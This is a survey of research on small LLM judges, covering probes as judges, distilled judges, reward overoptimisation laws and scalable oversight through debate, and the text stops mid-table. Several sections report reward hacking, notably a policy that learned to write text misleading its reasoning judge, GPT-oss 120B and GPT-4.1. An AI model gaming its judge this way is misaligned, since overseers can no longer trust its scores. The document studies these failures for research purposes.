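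Imitating GPT-4 more closely may have made the JudgeLM 33B judge slightly worse at matching people's verdicts. It agrees with GPT-4 more often than the 3B JudgeLRM judge does (89.0% against 83.7%), but less often with people (75.2% against 77.7%). The two judges also have different base models, so closer imitation may not be the cause.

Raychev and colleagues' results have the same ceiling: a small judge's 83.2% agreement with Gold can't show which of Gold's mistakes it has learned.

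Developers can find the mistakes a small judge inherits from its teacher only with labels from another source, such as people or an answer key. Singh and colleagues had a teacher model write the analyses for their training data, but used an answer key to choose the good examples. In DPO, the analyses with wrong verdicts served as examples of what to avoid. The teacher's accuracy therefore no longer limits the accuracy of the small judge's verdicts. However, this method requires questions with known answers, and an analysis can still reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

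### What a probe finds in a small model

When Xie and colleagues had models write verdicts on single criteria, the small ones did poorly. The researchers then trained linear probes on the same models to predict GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels. Their science test used 1,500 questions, each with about 7.5 criteria and two answers, a reference answer and one by Qwen3 4B. They trained the probes on 1,000 questions, used 200 to choose the layer and the cut-off between yes and no, and tested on the remaining 300. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on GPT-4o's verdicts and then had it write its own.

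| Judge | Written | Yes/No probability | Probe | Written, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 43.3 | 79.3 | 60.7 |
| 1.7B | 44.3 | 44.9 | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| 4B | 49.6 | 73.8 | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| 8B | 60.9 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 64.2 |

The probe raises the 1.7B judge's score by 39.2 points. Without probes, when both models write their verdicts, the 1.7B judge trails the 8B judge by 16.6 points, so the recovery ratio is 236%. More importantly, the gap shrinks to 2.9 points when both models have probes.

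Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain useful information about whether an answer meets a criterion but don't reliably express it. The 1.7B model's mistakes fit this conclusion. Its written verdicts were far too lenient, with wrong acceptances making up 33.7% of all decisions and wrong rejections 4.2%. One criterion required an explanation that fusion releases energy by converting mass. The answer mentioned only that hydrogen fuses into helium, but the written verdict accepted it, while the probe did not. Only the probe was right on 33.0% of decisions, and only the written verdict was right on 7.8%.

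Some of the probe's advantage, however, comes simply from how the researchers set the cut-offs. They chose the probe's cut-off to give the best results on the development questions, but fixed the cut-off for the Yes/No probabilities at the point where the two answers are equally likely. A model that leans towards "Yes" would probably score much better with an adjusted cut-off.

A probe on the first of the 1.7B model's 28 layers reached 73.8%, almost 30 points more than the full model's written verdicts. A single layer can hardly work through a science question, so the probe must be using fairly shallow cues, perhaps that GPT-4o rarely accepts certain kinds of criteria or that an answer looks incomplete. Probes on the middle and later layers gained about 10 more points, which is better evidence that the model has assessed the answer's content.

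A small model can also learn to express its verdicts. On PointRubric, the set of general questions, fine-tuning raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 51.8% to 90.2%, above its probe's 87.5%. But it lowered the 8B model's score from 88.8% to 84.6%. The training examples showed the whole rubric at once, while the test presented one criterion at a time, and this mismatch may have hurt a model that was already good at the task.

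On PointRubric, the 4B and 8B probes agree with GPT-4o on 91.3% and 91.4% of criteria, weighted by importance. The human checker agreed with GPT-4o about as often (90.9%), and their disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as clarity and completeness. A probe that agreed with GPT-4o more often would not necessarily be a better judge.

### How many labels, and how far they carry

The 1.7B probe needed few labels. It scored 76.7% with 50 training questions, 80.5% with 100, and 83.4% with 1,000. A hundred questions amount to about 1,500 verdicts, plus those on the development questions. GPT-4o's labels for all 1,200 training and development questions cost $11.62. The probe is also fast, which matters because Xie and colleagues wanted to use it as a reward for training policies. It checked 385 criteria in 31 seconds, while the 8B model took 492 seconds to write its verdicts.

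The probe was less accurate on answers by other models. When the researchers added answers by Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B to the test, its score fell from 83.5% to 74.1%, still much better than the 39.4% that the written verdicts scored on the same test. Half of the answers in this larger test were the original ones, so the probe's score on the new answers alone was probably nearer 65%.

Probes were also less accurate on subjects they weren't trained on. In a separate experiment, a probe trained on science criteria scored 71.8% on medical ones, compared with 78.2% for a probe trained on medicine. On science criteria, the medical probe scored 70.2% and the science probe 75.4%. Oddly, the science probe's total scores for medical answers correlated better with GPT-4o's than the medical probe's did (0.79 against 0.62). Lower accuracy on single criteria therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse rankings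 of whole answers.

### Representation-as-a-judge

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICLR 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues call judging by probe "representation-as-a-judge". They hypothesize that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than writing one, so a small model's internal states may contain enough information to judge an answer even when its written verdicts are poor.

The researchers collected Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school maths, harder maths and graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers then kept equal numbers of answers at each score and trained probes to predict either the exact score or whether it was at least 4. The table gives the unweighted average F1 score across the 15 combinations of dataset and quality.

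| Model | Exact score, written | Exact score, probe | High or low, written | High or low, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18.0 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 49.1 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.3 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 51.0 | 58.2 | 78.3 |

With written scores, the 8B model is the best of the four. With probes, size hardly matters, and the 1.7B model is slightly ahead. However, balancing the scores left very little data. DeepSeek-V3 gave the lowest fluency score to only 17 of the grade-school answers, so the balanced set has 85 answers, 17 of them in the test set. One verdict in that test set changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

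The probes barely transferred from one dataset to another. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.7B model's high-or-low probe on one maths dataset and tested it on the other, the average F1 was 45.6, compared with 80.5 when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. A judge that always answered "low" would score 45, because 60% of the answers in these balanced sets are low. Li and colleagues describe the transferred results as comparable to the same-dataset results, but their figures contradict this.

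This weakens the hypothesis about capacity. If the probes were detecting a general signal of whether an answer is logical or factually accurate, they should work on both kinds of maths problem. Xie and colleagues' probes transferred much better, perhaps because they were trained on thousands of labels and each prompt specified exactly what to check.

A probe that works on only one dataset can still be useful for selecting training examples, because sorting good examples from bad ones doesn't require exact scores. Li and colleagues used the 1.7B model's probes to select training examples for Llama 2 7B, and the resulting models performed about as well as those trained on examples DeepSeek-V3 selected.

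### Weaver: 33 judges in one small model

The teacher can also be a whole panel. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 LLM judges and reward models of up to 72B parameters into a system called Weaver. It estimates how accurate each judge is, mostly without knowing the right answers, from how often pairs of judges agree:

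P(both accept) = P(answer right) · a₁a₂ + P(answer wrong) · b₁b₂

Here a is the rate at which a judge accepts right answers and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and two judges each accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Each accepts 55% of answers overall. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer about 30% of the time, but because both accept right answers more often than wrong ones, the figure is 36.5%. Weaver uses a small labelled sample, 1% of the data, to estimate the share of right answers. It then finds the values of a and b that best explain how often each pair of judges agrees, and gives more accurate judges more weight.

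The formula assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but Kohli's results contradict this. Two judges that share a bias also agree unusually often, so Weaver may count their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

Weaver still worked well. For each question on four maths, science and knowledge benchmarks, it chose one of 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and its choice was right 87.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer gave 72.2%, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.9%.

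Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and answer. They report that it keeps 98.2% of Weaver's performance. Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the small model would score about 71%. Judging 100 answers takes 1.01 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) with the small model and 35.35 with the full panel. The small model therefore uses 97% less compute, although the paper gives the reduction as 99.97%.

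Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the model for a specific task on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. It only had to learn what separates good from bad answers in a narrow setting, which helps explain how it could do well even though a model this small can't know much graduate-level science. The result is encouraging for a team that judges the same kind of answer millions of times, but it provides little evidence about performance on new tasks.

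### How long a trained judge stays accurate

New models give different answers from older ones, and Singh and colleagues tested how this affects judges trained on the older answers. They sorted nine answering models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. They trained three judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

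The table gives the results for judges trained with DPO, in percentage points.

| Judge | Trained on weak: accuracy on strong answers minus weak | Gain on strong answers from training on strong | Change on weak answers from training on strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

With all three training methods, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. The problem is the mismatch between training and use. Strong answers are not simply harder to judge, because the DPO judges trained on them scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones. Judges trained on strong answers lost little on weak ones, so a team can usually replace an old judge with one retrained on strong answers.

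It is unclear whether larger judges gain more from retraining with DPO. Singh and colleagues write that they do and report a 7.6-point gain for the 24B judge, but their chart shows gains of 4.4 points for that judge and 7.0 for the 8B Llama judge.

A team doesn't need to retrain a judge from scratch. The researchers took judges trained on weak answers and continued training them on strong ones. On strong answers, the Ministral and Mistral judges scored within 1 point of full retraining, while the Llama judge scored 3.3 points below it.

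The weak and strong groups only approximate old and new models. Ministral 8B, from October 2024, is in the weak group, while the Qwen2.5 models, from September 2024, are in the strong one. The experiment therefore measures a change in the answering model's strength more than a change in its release date.

Judges were also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Singh and colleagues compared new answers to questions from the training set with new answers to questions the judge had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was about 4 points for each 8B judge and 6.7 for the 24B judge, with a maximum of 10.2. The judges had probably learned the solutions to some of the training questions, which would be like having a reference answer in memory. A larger model can memorise more of them. A team that tests its judge on new answers to training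 questions will overestimate how well it handles unseen questions, especially if the judge is large.

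## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

A trained judge loses accuracy when a different model writes the answers, and reinforcement learning changes the answering model with every update. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore only weakly predicts how good a policy it will train. In a study of creative writing, larger judges did train better policies. But judges that reasoned before deciding usually trained worse policies than judges that didn't, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate. A study of general instructions found nearly the opposite. In both studies, the judges that trained better policies were the ones most like the model that graded the policies.

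### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge gives top marks to a kind of bad answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 tries. On a fixed test set, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In training, those answers get high rewards, so each update makes them more likely. After enough updates the policy may write little else, and the judge is then wrong most of the time. Researchers use the terms reward overoptimisation and reward hacking for this pattern, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

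Purely random mistakes do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward model whose score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. If an answer scores a certain amount above average, the share of that amount that reflects real quality is, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise in the scores has half the variance of the answers' quality, quality accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 2 points better. Choosing answers with ever higher scores therefore keeps raising their average quality, but by less than the scores rise.

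An actual fall in quality must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

### The formulas of 2022

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels to measure overoptimisation than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6B reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each small model and treated the 6B model's score as the true reward.

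They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the answers the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation produces gains at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce those gains later. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

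Best-of-N sampling moves the policy slowly as N grows, because its KL divergence is only log N − (N − 1)/N. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the whole gain would vanish at about 50 billion answers, according to the formula. Reinforcement learning's KL divergence isn't limited in this way, although reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same true reward.

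Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every reward model size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves it further out and raises it. Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that test results do predict how well a reward model works in use. Models with the same loss on held-out pairs gave similar results in best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. But they were all scalar models trained in the same way on labels from the same source, and the later studies compare judges that differ much more.

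The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data. In its mathematical model, no policy can gain more than

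σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of labelled comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, further optimisation can't help, because the labels contain no more information to exploit. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 2.3.

In experiments that used a 70B reward model as the ground truth, the peak gain did grow roughly with √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. But for the 0.6B reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M). The √log M form fitted the results at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, but the formula has no term for reward model size.

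### Choosing the best of many answers with a flawed judge

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) works out when drawing more answers stops helping. In its model, each answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution. The ideal answer is one number, and the judge's favourite may be another. The judge scores answers higher the closer they are to its favourite, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer.

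In this invented example, the ideal answer is 0 and the policy's answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected squared error of the chosen answer.

| Judge's favourite | 1 answer | 5 answers | 100 answers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect judge) | 2 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0 |
| −2 (badly wrong judge) | 2 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 4 |

Even the bad judge helps at first, because moving from the starting point of 1 toward the judge's preferred answer of −2 brings the chosen answer closer to the best one, 0. This judge does best when choosing among five answers, and with 100 its choice is worse than an answer picked at random. With enough answers, the error depends only on how wrong the judge is.

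Halder and Pehlevan also state the condition in a more general form that doesn't require answers to be numbers on a line. Choosing by score helps if higher scores go with smaller errors. It can make results worse if the worst answers tend to get the most extreme scores, because choosing strictly then picks out the judge's largest mistakes. One remedy is to choose less strictly, drawing answers at random but favoring those with higher scores. For a flawed judge, an intermediate level of strictness works best.

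Halder and Pehlevan found both effects when Llama 3 8B answered grade-school maths questions and Mistral 7B judged the answers with a simple prompt. There was a best number of answers and a best degree of strictness. When a specialised maths reward model judged the answers instead, the error kept falling as the number of answers grew, but slowly. At the fitted rate, doubling that number would cut the error by about 12%, compared with 75% for a perfect judge in the simple model. The researchers describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative, and it rests on one set of easy questions.

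### Larger judges trained better story writers

In their October 2026 study, Raychev and colleagues tested how judge size affects training. They trained Qwen3 policies from 0.6B to 8B to write stories, using Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B trained on verdicts from Gold, their 32B judge. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The training program dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other, and otherwise trained the policy on it with DPO. The policy wrote new stories throughout training, so the judge always compared stories from the current policy.

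Gold then compared stories from snapshots of the policies, saved every 10 updates over about 460 updates. The researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means a 91% chance. Only rating differences within one set of comparisons are meaningful, and a different judge would produce different ratings.

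The researchers fitted the ratings to the logarithms of judge size and policy size, using the average of the five best snapshots from each run. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge, which gives its verdict without reasoning, was associated with a policy rating 136 Elo points higher. By the formula above, the policy trained with the larger judge would win about 69% of comparisons. Doubling the size of the policy was associated with a gain of 176 points, or a win rate of 73%. With judges that reason first, which the paper calls thinking judges, the gains were 116 points for doubling the judge and 119 for doubling the policy.

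The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4B policy reached 1467 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. An 8B policy trained with a 4B judge reached 1645, only slightly higher, so a team that needs to deploy a small model can get about as much improvement from a larger judge during training as from a larger policy.

The 136-point figure is an average over the whole range, and the gain varies from step to step. From 4B to 14B, it is about 90 points per doubling. Among thinking judges, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B (1488 against 1437). The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for only 16 runs, and the researchers trained each combination of policy and judge once.

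Training the judge mattered a great deal too. With both models at 4B, the policy peaked at 961 points under a trained answer-only judge and at 476 under an untrained one. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons.)

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

The thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons the answer-only judge trained the better policy. The table shows the answer-only judge's advantage, measured at each policy's best snapshot.

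| Policy | Judge | Advantage in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average advantage was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 67%. With a 4B judge, the advantage grew with every increase in policy size. Larger policies also peaked earlier under the thinking judge. The 8B policy peaked after about 130 updates, the 4B policy after about 320, and the two smaller ones near the last rated snapshot. Stronger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect, but they compared only two policy sizes and measured distance from the starting model instead of the number of updates.

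One run shows overoptimisation. Between updates 320 and 460, a 4B thinking judge's rating of the 4B policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while Gold's rating of the same policy fell from 803 to 501. On average, policies trained with thinking judges lost 130 points between their peak and the last rated snapshot, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

The less accurate of two versions of the same judge also trained the better policy. The judge, a 4B thinking model, agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300 steps. Both versions reason before judging and learned by the same method, so differences in reasoning or training method can't explain the result. However, the researchers made this comparison only once.

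Raychev and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that the thinking judges were rewarded in training only for their verdicts, so they may have learned reasoning that leads to the right verdict on human-written stories but not on the policy's. The second is that some pairs of stories change the policy's weights more than others, so two judges that are wrong equally often can push the policy in different directions.

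### Gold's ratings and the quality of the stories

Gold was trained on votes on human-written stories, and nobody has checked how well it judges stories by a heavily trained policy. One result gives reason to doubt that it judges them well. When a 4B answer-only judge was used to train a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best snapshot began with the same line. Few readers would call that good creative writing, but Gold compares only two stories at a time, so its scores can't reflect that thousands of others start the same way.

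The comparison between the two kinds of judge may also be unfair. Gold is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by copying verdicts, like the answer-only judges. If Gold and these judges share habits that only show on unusual stories, Gold will overrate a policy that has adapted to those habits. Raychev and colleagues mention this possibility. The two kinds of judge also differ in both training method and whether they reason, so the result can't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

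A small check with another judge supports these doubts. Qwen3 235B compared stories from the best snapshots of four 4B policies, two trained with 4B judges and two with 14B judges. The answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The researchers call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which kind of judge is better. But Gold's ratings predict about 60 wins, or 75%, well above the interval, so Qwen3's judgments evidently don't show as large an advantage as Gold's do.

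No human raters compared the stories. The finding that larger judges train better policies also depends on Gold's ratings, but it is less vulnerable to the problem of resemblance because judges of every size learned from Gold in the same way.

### Policies trained with probe rewards

Xie and colleagues found a similar reversal with their probes. They trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on 1,600 science questions with GRPO, changing only the judge that checked each criterion. GPT-4o then graded the resulting policies on 100 other questions.

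| Judge used in training | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The probes judged fixed answers more accurately with every increase in size, but the largest probe trained the worst policy. The 1.7B probe also did better than the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts, although the 8B judge took 10.7 times as long to judge.

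The ranking of the five trained policies is uncertain because their intervals all overlap, though only barely for those trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes, and each policy comes from a single training run. The probes used as rewards were trained on only 500 labelled answers, while the accuracy figures come from probes trained on 2,400, so the 8B probe used as a reward may not have been the most accurate.

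Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly every answer full marks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. In eight groups of four answers from the end of training, the 8B probe's rewards averaged 1.000, with a standard deviation within groups of 0.0005. The average was 0.911 for the 1.7B probe, with a standard deviation of 0.032, and 0.706 for the written verdicts, with a standard deviation of 0.102.

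Saturation may be a result of overoptimisation as much as a cause of the poor score. By the end of training, the 8B probe gave almost perfect scores to a policy that GPT-4o scored at 0.506, so the policy had apparently learned to write answers that the probe overrated. The usual version of GRPO would then make this worse, because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns differences of 0.0005 into full-sized training signals even if they are meaningless. Rewards from earlier in the run would show whether saturation or overoptimisation came first.

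The improvement over the starting policy is much better supported. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had produced each answer. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 cases and the starting policy in 6. The trained policy also answered 38.8% of a separate set of graduate-level science questions correctly, up from 33.5%.

### The Meta and Yale study

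*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) found that reasoning judges trained better policies than non-reasoning judges. GPT-oss 120B, a reasoning model, labelled the training data for the smaller Qwen3 judges and also graded the final policies. The judges scored single answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate GPT-oss 120B's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

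The table shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-oss 120B on fixed answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also gives credit for close scores. The last column shows whether GPT-oss 120B still scored the policies highly at the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | High final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | No |
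| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied first | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied first | 0.893 | Yes |

Agreement didn't predict which judges worked. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a 4B judge with one of the lowest succeeded. Among judges without reasoning, a larger size raised the peak in quality and delayed the fall, much as in the 2022 experiments, but no size from 1.7B to 14B prevented the fall. Rubrics written by GPT-oss 120B improved the 14B judge's agreement but didn't prevent the fall either.

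However, when Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and instead consistently wrote text that misled the judge into giving high scores. The same text misled GPT-oss 120B, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against it. GPT-4.1, a model from outside the experiment, was misled too. When it graded the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models of 2025.

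A judge that copies a larger model's reasoning seems to pick up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can also exploit the large one. The judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, and GPT-oss 120B gave lower scores to the policies that exploited them. On this reading, none of the judges trained a good model in the long run, and the scores differed because GPT-oss 120B detected only some of the exploits.

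This helps reconcile the study with the one on creative writing. Raychev and colleagues used a grader that doesn't reason and found that judges that don't reason did better, while Liu, Yu and colleagues used a grader that reasons and found that judges that had copied its reasoning did better. In both studies, judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning trained policies that the grader rated poorly or that declined early. Pairwise judging can't explain the different results, because Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their experiment with judges that compared two answers.

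The length of training may also matter. In the Meta and Yale study, scores from GPT-oss 120B rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then jumped, probably when the policies learned to mislead the judge. The creative-writing ratings cover only about the first 460 updates.

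## Judges weaker than the models they judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues read a trained policy's answers and discovered that it was misleading its judges. This check works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight means reliably supervising models more capable than their supervisors, including on work where possibly no one can recognise the right answer.

In earlier experiments, most of the guidance that helped small judges came from someone who knew what a good answer looked like. Criticism from a stronger model can replace some of that guidance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains of 14 to 16 points for three weak judges and none for two others. The outlook is worse when the gap between judge and model is much wider. In three of the four simulated oversight games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*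 (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a much stronger model was below 14%.

### Where guidance could come from

The difficulty rests on three claims:

- Guidance works best when its author knows what a good answer is.
- For work beyond human ability, no such author may exist.
- The guidance must then come from the judge itself, from other models or from the model being judged.

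The guidance writer's knowledge matters, as the results with human-written rubrics and wrong reference answers showed. But a writer can often say what a good answer must contain without being able to produce one. A hospital, for example, can specify how quiet and reliable a new ventilator must be without knowing how to build it.

Writing such a specification still takes some knowledge of the subject. To write a good rubric for the database question on RubricBench, the annotator had to recognise that the request was unrealistic, and the model missed this. People who write criteria for work they don't understand could easily make the same mistake.

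Some work beyond human ability can still be checked reliably. A program can verify a formal proof however hard it was to find, and some harm becomes visible soon after it happens. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, pool the warnings of several weak overseers and make the system more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each harmless one. This keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen limit, but only if someone or something observes the harm, so it can't help with a research plan whose flaw nobody notices for years.

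When neither people nor programs can supply guidance, the judge is a poor source of it. The reference answers it writes help mainly on questions it can already answer, and the rubrics it writes omit much of what people would require. Guidance from stronger models draws on more knowledge, but the judge then has to assess whether that guidance is correct. The model being judged is the least trustworthy source, because training rewards it for getting high scores from the judge.

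### Is checking easier than solving?

A weak judge may still be able to assess a stronger model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Computer scientists formalize this idea as the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies it to a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. The person accepts only if the answer passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks fail independently, a false claim has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks. Such checks are much harder to find for a legal opinion than for a sudoku. Extra checks also add little if they miss the same errors, just as a panel adds little when its judges make the same mistakes.

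Language models can catch some wrong answers to problems they often get wrong themselves. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of the proposed answers correctly. This comparison exaggerates how much easier checking is, because if a model solves 60% of the problems, a checker that accepts all of its answers is already right 60% of the time.

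Judging an answer sometimes requires solving the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge decided whether the final answer to a maths problem was right. The answer can be correct even if the reasoning is flawed, so a judge that finds a flaw may still have to work out the answer from scratch. Checking can even be harder than solving. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could write correct ones themselves.

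### Debate and one-sided argument

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a stronger model do part of the checking. In their method, called debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

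In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test, with nine sets of questions and four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, which argues for one answer unopposed. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy on every set. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

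A more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. The debaters were then passing on privileged information, and a judge that read the article itself did better still. When nothing was hidden in the text-only questions, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate.
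- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

The stronger judges were generally more accurate than the weaker ones after reading the same debates, so debate did not remove the effect of the judge's ability.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the model's existing errors. In debate, where an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

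### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues' study of May 2026 used a fairer form of consultancy. A strong model solves a problem and defends its answer, and a weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model reads the answer and argues that it is right or wrong, according to its own assessment. Neither copy has to defend an answer it would not have chosen, and the judge sees the whole problem.

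The tests used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how much adding a critic changed the judge's macro-F1. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts that were based on its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

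| Strong model | Judge | Solved alone (%) | Gain from critic | Judge checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B (code) | Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
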